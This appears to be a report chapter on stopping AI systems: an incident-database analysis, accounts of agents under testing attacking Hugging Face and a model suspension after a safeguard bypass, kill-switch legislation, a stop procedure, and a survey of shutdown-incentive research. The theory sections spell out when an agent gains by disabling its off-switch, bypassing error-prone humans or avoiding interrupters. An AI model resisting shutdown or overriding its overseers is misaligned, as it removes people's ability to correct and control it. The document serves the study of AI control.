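Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. He used 80 of the incidents to develop classification rules, then applied them to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently recorded for each incident whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped it, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had registered beforehand, and decided the hard cases himself.

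The AI turned out to be incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No stop: nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use an available means | 506 |
| No stop: the technology to stop the system did not exist | 126 |
| No stop: somebody could have stopped the system but did not | 340 |
| A company or other private body withdrew the system | 76 |
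| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff worked at the time | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or about 80%. The definition of a stop is strict, so it excludes some actions taken after the harm. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as "no stop" because the collision was already over. Kill switches in the narrow sense account for only 32 of the 241 stops.

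The 340 cases in which an available stop went unused resemble the escalator, and an organisation can do the most about them by itself. The 506 cases of missing authority are harder to interpret because they include deepfakes and other fabricated content that spread through online platforms. The coding rules treated these as a legal gap, but Perez acknowledges that a reader more concerned with the difficulty of screening such content could classify many of them as technical gaps.

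The balance also reverses for agentic systems, which matter most here. Among those with no stop available, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. But 15 of those 30 were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents. The data therefore provide very little evidence on whether a company that runs an office agent is more likely to lack a switch or the authority to use it.

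Coding by language models is also uncertain. The two models chose the same stop mechanism in 80% of incidents, but the chance-corrected score that Perez reports implies that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, because so many incidents fell into the "no stop" category. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in 60% of cases, against roughly 41% by chance. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. The two models can evidently also make the same mistake, since Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing difficult ones, and changed the coding of five.

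A larger problem is that the database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses cases where an employee notices a faulty agent and switches it off before it does any damage. The true share of faulty systems that somebody stops is therefore probably higher than 20%, and could be much higher. The database is more useful for comparing kinds of stop. When a reported harm was interrupted, an institution usually interrupted it, after some person or office had decided that the institution was entitled to do so.

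### Hugging Face stops an attack from an unknown source

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The dates below come from OpenAI's reports and press coverage of them.

- **11 to 13 July:** The attack takes place. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detect and stop it without knowing who is responsible.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it.
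- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents, which it had been testing, were probably the source, and moves to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses this publicly.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had described a single system that strayed from its task.

Hugging Face could protect itself without identifying the attacker, because it had authority over its own servers and unauthorised activity on them was enough evidence to act. Waiting to find out whose agents were responsible would have taken at least a week.

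Hugging Face had the evidence but could not stop the agents, which were running at OpenAI. OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop them, but it did not connect them to the attack until a week after the attack had ended.

A company that runs agents can shorten this gap by giving outsiders a way to report them. Reports should go to someone who can check them against the agents' logs and stop the agents, rather than to a customer-service queue. Victims also have to know whom to contact, which is harder. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would have the government's standards institute develop guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them. Such guidelines would help only if the agent's operator followed them.

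The first report of an incident may also be badly incomplete. A stop aimed at one stray agent would have left hundreds of others running. When responders don't know how many agents are involved, they should stop every agent in the same test or task, then release the ones they can clear.

### Anthropic withdraws two models from everyone

The US order described in the previous section was aimed at foreign nationals, but it shut down two Anthropic models worldwide because the company could not check its users' nationality. Fable 5, the public version, diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted, and only a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies could use it.

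- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic cuts off everyone.
- **26 June:** The New York Times reports that the government has loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls.
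- **1 July:** Fable 5 is available worldwide again.

The means to stop the service worked well. The disagreement was about everything else.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government has not published the directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot judge whether the stop was justified. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method before the models returned, which suggests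 there was something to fix but does not show that the danger warranted nineteen days without the public model.

Aviation has a clearer way to end a stop. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second crash and before investigators had found the cause. The US order had no expiry date and did not depend on a completed investigation. The regulator lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the repairs that each aircraft needed before its next flight. This rule, which allows a stop on preliminary evidence but a restart only after a completed repair, also suits an AI agent, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

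Someone also has to be responsible for the system while it is stopped. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A stopped agent may also depend on something that someone trying to help could switch off, such as the network block that keeps its orphaned sub-agents from sending anything.

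### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding duty or power to stop anything. Of these, only the laws of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam apply to an AI system in operation. The others cover actions such as suspending a service or revoking a licence.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and in critical infrastructure. The company that supplies the system must build in the stop, and the organisation that uses it must assign people to oversee it. Another article requires that organisation to suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act does not specify who within the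 organisation may order a stop or what evidence they need, and no public authority may use the button. Authorities can have a dangerous product withdrawn from the market, and the European Commission can require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Designers have time to decide what the Act leaves open, and should do so before they build the stop button.

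South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the company has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no particular office has prepared to use the power. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is more complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

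The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Anadolu Agency describes its main provisions:

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
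| Duty | Keep the ability to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power, disable single abilities or shut the model down |
| Triggers | The system sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer never intended, or its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Who gives the order | The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
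| Who carries it out | The company |
| Limits | The order must be proportionate to the danger, starting with narrower measures where these are enough |
| Review | The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and can later go to court, but the order stays in force |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order |

This answers Perez's questions more fully than the EU Act does. It names who gives the order and lists the triggers. The company must be able to disable individual abilities, so the government can ask for less than a complete shutdown. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents are covered.

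However, the bill might not have applied to either case from the summer of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, it excludes incidents during structured testing, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would apparently not trigger the emergency power. The Fable 5 dispute began when people found a way around a safeguard, which does not obviously match the bill's list of things that the system itself does. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended.

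Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models but let companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would go further than either by letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of these bills is law. The House was due to leave in mid-September until after the midterm elections, and Semafor reported that only a different bill, which senators from both parties were still drafting, had a chance before 2027.

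In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, contains no binding duty to stop a system, and its AI Transparency Act affects only a licensee's right to use one. California has stronger powers over particular industries. It suspended the permits for Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian.

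### Objections to a required kill switch

Senator Paul objected mainly to the breadth of the duty, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a fair question about a bill with an open-ended scope. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue, although a prescription program that relies on a covered model would still stop working if that model were shut down.

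The most practical concern is how a shutdown would affect services that depend on the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a sudden shutdown could disrupt other companies' work overnight. Smaller firms are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. The sponsors' bill partly addresses this, since it could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and a backup is useful only if the customer has tried it. Each organisation therefore needs its own list of the work that depends on a model and a way to do the important parts without it.

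A wrongful stop can also do harm that outlasts the stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court found the order too sweeping, but the government issued a second one with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and *The Law of Stop* cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs were lost, although the spill itself also hurt the region. On a smaller scale, one British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. They caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each.

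Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to obey even a mistaken order while appealing it. That is sensible if the danger is real, because suspending the order during an appeal would let the system keep running. Protection against mistakes therefore has to come before the order, from clear triggers and narrow measures. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when. That criticism is only partly right for this bill. Its lists are specific, but "pursuing a goal its developer never intended" could describe almost any serious software error.

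Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, expects the duty to create "a sort of false baseline of safety". In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he predicts that companies would meet only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. He also fears that a government would abuse the power. The article adds that an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed partly because of concerns about government control.

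Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Moran says AI should keep advancing as long as people keep the ability to control it. Their strongest argument comes from a supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The false baseline that Thierer objects to is a problem only if companies would otherwise do more than the minimum. In a survey cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey comes from Kiteworks, which sells security software, and it covers businesses that use AI rather than the developers the bill targets. Still, it gives little reason to think that competition is already producing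 good switches. Requiring regular tests of the shutdown mechanism is the best way to meet Thierer's objection.

The worry about abuse is harder to answer. The bill gives officials no direct access to a company's servers, so a company could refuse an unlawful order, but few would when the penalty is up to $20 million a day. Kennedy's bill removes the risk of abuse by leaving the switch with the companies, but it relies on them to halt their own products while those products are earning money.

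### How much evidence is enough

The broader a stop is, the more harm it does if it turns out to be a mistake, so it should need stronger evidence. Let *q* be the chance that the system is really doing harm, *H* the harm that an immediate stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a system that was working properly. Stopping is worthwhile when:

`q > C / (C + H)`

Suppose that an immediate stop would prevent $100,000 of damage. With invented costs for three kinds of stop, the thresholds are:

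| Stop | Cost if mistaken | Stop if the chance of real harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $1,000 | 1% |
| All the company's agents | $20,000 | 17% |
| The service to every customer | $400,000 | 80% |

A vague suspicion is enough to justify stopping one agent, so any employee can make that decision. Stopping the whole service requires someone who can judge the cost, and near-certainty when the possible damage is relatively small. Both decisions require less certainty as the possible damage grows. If the damage could reach $10 million, a 4% chance of it is enough to stop the whole service.

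The calculation assumes that each stop would prevent the same harm. If stopping one agent might be enough, the company should follow the order of escalation from the previous section and treat each failed stop as evidence that a broader one is needed. A company that can only stop everything, as was the case for Anthropic in June, must either meet the highest threshold even for a minor problem or accept a lot of unnecessary disruption.

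### A one-page stop procedure

An organisation that runs its own agents can adapt the following page. The times are starting points, and regular drills should show whether people can meet them.

| Role | May stop | On what evidence | If they do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who works with the agent | That agent and its sub-agents | Any action outside its task, without proof of harm | No substitute is needed |
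| Engineer on call | All agents and their outside connections | Traffic continues 30 seconds after the first stop, a second agent shows the same fault, or an outsider's report matches the logs | A second engineer after 5 minutes, and an automatic stop after 10 |
| Operations director | The service to customers, or the account with the model's provider | Harm continues after the engineer's stop, or a government agency orders it | A named deputy after 10 minutes |
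| Service owner | Nothing, but moves dependent work to its fallback | Any stop by the engineer or director | A named deputy, at once |
| Safety lead | Nothing, but decides on the restart | The conditions below | A named deputy, and otherwise the system stays stopped |

1. **Stop before investigating.** Nobody has to find the cause first. If the engineer is still unsure when the time runs out, the agents stop, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.
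2. **Check who is asking.** Staff use the stop control through their own accounts, and a name in a chat message does not count. The director confirms a government order by contacting the agency through a number already on file.
3. **Listen to outsiders.** The company publishes an address for reports about its agents. Whoever monitors it can wake the engineer on call at any hour.
4. **Answer the person who pressed the button.** Within a minute, they learn whether the system has stopped and who is now in charge.
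5. **Protect people who stop in good faith.** A mistaken stop leads to a review of the trigger and no reprimand.
6. **Keep the system secure.** The engineer lists everything that must stay on or stay blocked, and nobody changes it without asking them.
7. **Restart on evidence.** The safety lead records what went wrong, what has changed and which test showed that the change works. Nobody whose bonus or deadline depends on the system may approve the restart.

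## Judging whether the system will let itself be stopped

A stop procedure is useless if the agent has already disabled the switch. Keeping the switch outside the agent's reach reduces this risk, but an agent with broad access may still find a way to reach it or mislead the people who decide whether to use it. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the agent has a reason to interfere and whether its developer has removed that reason.

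Most research on this question models an agent as choosing whichever action scores highest on some measure of value, called utility or reward. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The proofs below are about idealised agents and apply to a real agent only as far as it behaves like an idealised one.

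### How a goal becomes a reason to resist

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the problem with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose the robot earns one point for delivering the coffee and zero otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its expected score from 0.95 to 1. This incentive doesn't depend on a fear of death, because the robot has to stay on to deliver the coffee.

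*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) mentions an experiment in which agents that learned from curiosity avoided dying in computer games, even though death only sent them back to the start. They avoided it because the start had become too familiar to be interesting.

The coffee argument assumes that the robot cares only about the coffee. If it also lost 0.1 points for tampering with its switch, that loss would outweigh the 0.05 points it gains by tampering. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection more generally in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that self-preservation may help with one goal and conflict with another, so the argument needs premises about all the agent's goals and how much each one counts. He is criticising the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when continuing would lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Such a catastrophe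 would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

A reviewer of an office agent is concerned with smaller harms than a threat to humanity, since an agent can ruin a company's accounts without posing one. Thorstad accepts that even sceptics are unlikely to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, so the remedies are worth examining.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible agent should tolerate or help with attempts to correct it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. An agent can meet the first requirement and fail the others, for example by obeying every stop command but ignoring a broken stop button.

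### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose building a robot that tries to get the best result for a person but is unsure what that person wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person it doesn't know. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.
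- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, that person will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off-switch alone, even though it is 90% sure that the action is good.

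People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

`9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e`

This exceeds 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the robot expects the person to be wrong more often than that, it estimates that bypassing the switch would serve the person's interests better.

The two kinds of mistake do not count equally. Let s be the share of good actions that the person wrongly stops and m the share of bad actions that they miss. The advantage of waiting over acting is then:

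`2 − 9s − 2m`

A person who misses every bad action but never stops a good one gives the robot no reason to bypass them, since waiting and acting are both worth 7. But if the person wrongly stops more than 22% of good actions, the robot gains by bypassing them, even if they catch every bad one. This is a problem for a company that wants its staff to stop agents on suspicion. The company can reduce it by making stops easy to reverse, because delaying a good action by an hour loses much less than 10.

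The robot's confidence matters even more. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the chance that the action is bad changes.

| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest human error rate at which waiting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

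An agent that is 99.9% sure of itself will wait only for a reviewer who is wrong less than once in 500 decisions. Few reviewers are that reliable, as the experiments on supervision showed. Overconfidence is therefore especially dangerous, because the more an agent overestimates its own judgement, the less reason it has to accept correction.

### The general result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot may have about the action. Let U be the action's value to the person and π(U) the chance that the person allows an action of that value. The robot's incentive to wait is:

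`Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}`

The first term is the average result of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do without asking. If the person allows exactly those actions that are worth at least 0, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning proves the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

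If the robot is certain of U, waiting can at best match acting, and any chance of human error makes it worse. For a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution, the incentive becomes:

`Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)`

Here μ is the average value the robot expects, σ² measures its uncertainty, and π′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

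Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car makes sound driving decisions and the toddler is a poor judge of them, so giving the child an off-switch would be irresponsible. But a robot that can decide that a toddler should not stop it can also decide this about an adult, and it may be wrong.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve this, because it would ask about everything and be of little use. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The robot does best when its uncertainty matches how much it really doesn't know, which a designer may find difficult to achieve or verify.

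Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch. It concludes that developers should not build such systems on machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

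### When the robot would rather not ask

The game assumes that the robot values information, but Neth doubts that every agent would. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse to ask because the answer could mislead it. Even an ordinary agent can be counted on to value information only if it is certain that it will update its beliefs by the exact rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable for complicated beliefs, and an agent that allows for its own mistakes can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

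The system can also mishear the person's answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice will refuse in the 10% of cases where she would dislike the hotel. But if Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, he should book without asking.

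Time can have the same effect. In the first example, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 2 more than acting. If each second of waiting reduces that advantage by 0.1, waiting is better only if the judge answers within 20 seconds, or within 9 seconds if the judge is wrong 10% of the time. An agent built on this principle would have a reason to skip the cancellation window for urgent actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from what the person does with the switch. If it has another source, such as the person's emails, it may disable the switch, read the emails, and then decide whether to act.

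*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result from Milli and colleagues, who showed that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders literally. However, in *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt prove that no policy with any chance of ignoring a stop can guarantee a good result, because there is always a possible situation in which disobeying does so much harm that shutting down would have been better.

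Both results can be true because the first compares outcomes when the robot understands the person well, and the second concerns whether there is a guarantee. The guarantee matters more for a kill switch, because the switch has to work when the agent has misunderstood what people want. That is when an agent that relies on its own judgement is most likely to override them. The off-switch game gives good reasons to build agents that ask before acting, but it does not show that they will stop when they think the person is wrong.

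### Learning to avoid the person with the button

An agent may learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Its trips outside earn an average of 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors. The person wanted to protect the robot from the rain but has taught it to avoid the more important job. A robot could learn in the same way to avoid places where people can reach its stop button.

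Orseau and Armstrong solve this by treating an interruption as a change to the agent's behaviour instead of a fact about the world. While somebody holds the button down, the robot follows an imposed policy, such as "stand still", and afterwards it should act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it learns.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards a target. With r for the reward just received, γ for the discount on later rewards, and s′ for the new situation, the targets are:

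- Q-learning: `r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)`, where a′ is the best action available next.
- Sarsa: `r + γ·Q(s′, a′)`, where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the warehouse robot can carry a box outside for a reward of 1, but half the time it goes out, a person forces it to stand still for a reward of 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning assigns the trip a value of 1, because it uses the reward for the best action, carrying the box, even when a person prevents that action. Sarsa includes the forced stops and assigns the trip a value of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. As a result, the Sarsa robot stays in to sort, while the Q-learning robot keeps going outside.

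Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. In this example, the change is to update the estimate with the action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is not a reliable alternative, because that can also bias what the robot learns.

### A button that sometimes has to fail

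Q-learning still has to find out that carrying a box is worth 1. If somebody stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never learn this. The proof therefore requires that, early in learning, the robot sometimes carries on after a person presses the button. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the button could work 90% of the time after the robot has been in a situation 100 times, and 99% after 10,000 times.

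That may be tolerable in a simulator, but not for a robot working among people. A designer could train the robot in simulation and then deploy it with a button that always works. If the robot has to keep learning on the job, the designer has to accept that a fully reliable button may leave it with wrong estimates of the situations in which people always stop it.

The proof also assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action infinitely often. It shows only that the bias disappears in the long run. Developers of language-model agents often use training methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the model actually took, so they can't assume the Q-learning result applies.

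Another difficulty arises when several agents learn together, because each can learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not naturally extend to such groups, and proposes a different one. In the warehouse, a robot that nobody has stopped might still learn to stay indoors after colliding with others that stopped in the yard.

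Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only one reason for the agent to avoid interruption. It assumes that the designer has specified the right rewards, and the agent still has no reason to protect or repair the button. An agent that acts as if nobody will stop it again might throw the button away because it has no use for it.

### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Utility indifference is a method intended to give an agent the same expected utility whether or not somebody presses a shutdown button. Armstrong first proposed compensating a learner for an interruption, and Soares and colleagues extended the idea to many kinds of agent. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth nothing. The designer adds a 10-point bonus if somebody presses the button. The agent then expects 10 points either way and gains nothing by preventing or causing the press.

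The bonus for being stopped has to match the value of continuing, which can change. Suppose the bonus is fixed at 10. If a new customer raises the value of the task to 12, the agent gains 2 by blocking the button. If the task becomes harder and its value falls to 8, the agent gains 2 by getting someone to press it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls this balance nearly impossible to achieve.

The designer could continually recalculate the bonus from the agent's own expectations, so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's cable blocks a shortcut that would save the agent 0.01 points, it will cut the cable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best result of this approach as an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off. The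 approach still does not meet Soares's requirement that the agent repair broken safety measures.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence the button, even when they lose something by doing so.

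Thorstad sets out the first theorem. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if it has no preference between continuing and shutting down. Suppose the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or press the button itself, and these choices lead to a press with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90%. If the agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7, trying to prevent the press is worth 9.4, and pressing the button is worth 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If shutting down were worth more than continuing, it would press the button itself.

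Most of the conditions are standard for a rational agent, such as having consistent preferences and planning by working backwards from what it expects to do later. The most disputable condition is that the agent cares only about the results of its choice, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad disputes this condition with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue in general but prefer to shut down when a person asks it to. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about the result may expect more harm from continuing.

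That reply works for an agent that already respects people's wishes, but a designer cannot assume that training has produced one. Thornley argues that training agents to dislike tampering with their buttons would be difficult. Thorstad answers that developers need such training only if the agent would otherwise ignore urgent requests to avoid a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that it would. But Thorstad's dog does not always do what he wants, and for ordinary failures the designer needs a kill switch that is more reliable than a well-trained dog.

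### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. Such an agent prefers ten coins in an hour to five in an hour, but has no preference between ten coins in one hour and 100 coins in two. *The Veto Variable* notes that, unlike the off-switch game, this proposal doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

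Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one offers a slightly higher salary. But an extra dollar will not decide between a career in music and one in law for someone who cannot compare them. Utility indifference fails because any small advantage can sway an indifferent agent. An agent that does not compare lifetimes of different lengths is much harder to sway, since even 1,000 extra coins would not make it prefer the longer one.

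Cullen and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026 by training agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. The agents collected coins and could delay their own shutdown by moving onto a button. Cullen and colleagues wanted them to choose among the possible lifetimes at random and collect as many coins as they could within whichever lifetime they got. They measured the randomness with this formula, where Pr(l) is the chance that the agent's lifetime has length l:

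`Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l)·log₂ Pr(l)`

An agent that chooses each of two lifetimes equally often scores 1 for neutrality, while one that takes the longer lifetime 90% of the time scores 0.47. The agents learned to score close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness.

Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still waste a lot of value. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or delay its shutdown and collect 100 coins in five. An ordinary agent chooses the longer lifetime and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent chooses each lifetime half the time and averages 50.5. The neutral agent still receives a perfect score for usefulness because it collects as many coins as possible within each lifetime. A designer can make this loss as large as they like by adding coins that only the longer-lived agent can reach. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their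 measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

The loss arises only when the agent can influence how long it runs. In an office, the operator can decide this instead and give the agent more time for a valuable task, so a neutral agent may lose little. More concerning, these agents still delay their own shutdown about half the time when they give up nothing by doing so. Neutrality removes a reason to spend effort on interfering, but the designer still has to keep the agent away from the shutdown controls.

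### Why a large penalty is not enough

A simpler idea is to penalise an agent for ignoring a stop command, say by 1,000 points. The agent will then stop a task worth 900 points but continue one worth 1,100. Raising the penalty to a million only raises the task value above which the agent will disobey. Doubt also weakens the penalty. If the agent assigns only a 10% chance to the command being genuine, the expected penalty falls from 1,000 points to 100.

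A designer who can limit the value of any task can set the penalty for disobeying a stop command above that limit. But no finite penalty guarantees obedience, because the system could still disobey if the task is valuable enough or the command is doubtful enough.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues give the stop command lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the stop command and considers the task only if they are equal on that, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. The paper suggests that language models could similarly rank the moral principles in a developer's instructions above anything a user asks for.

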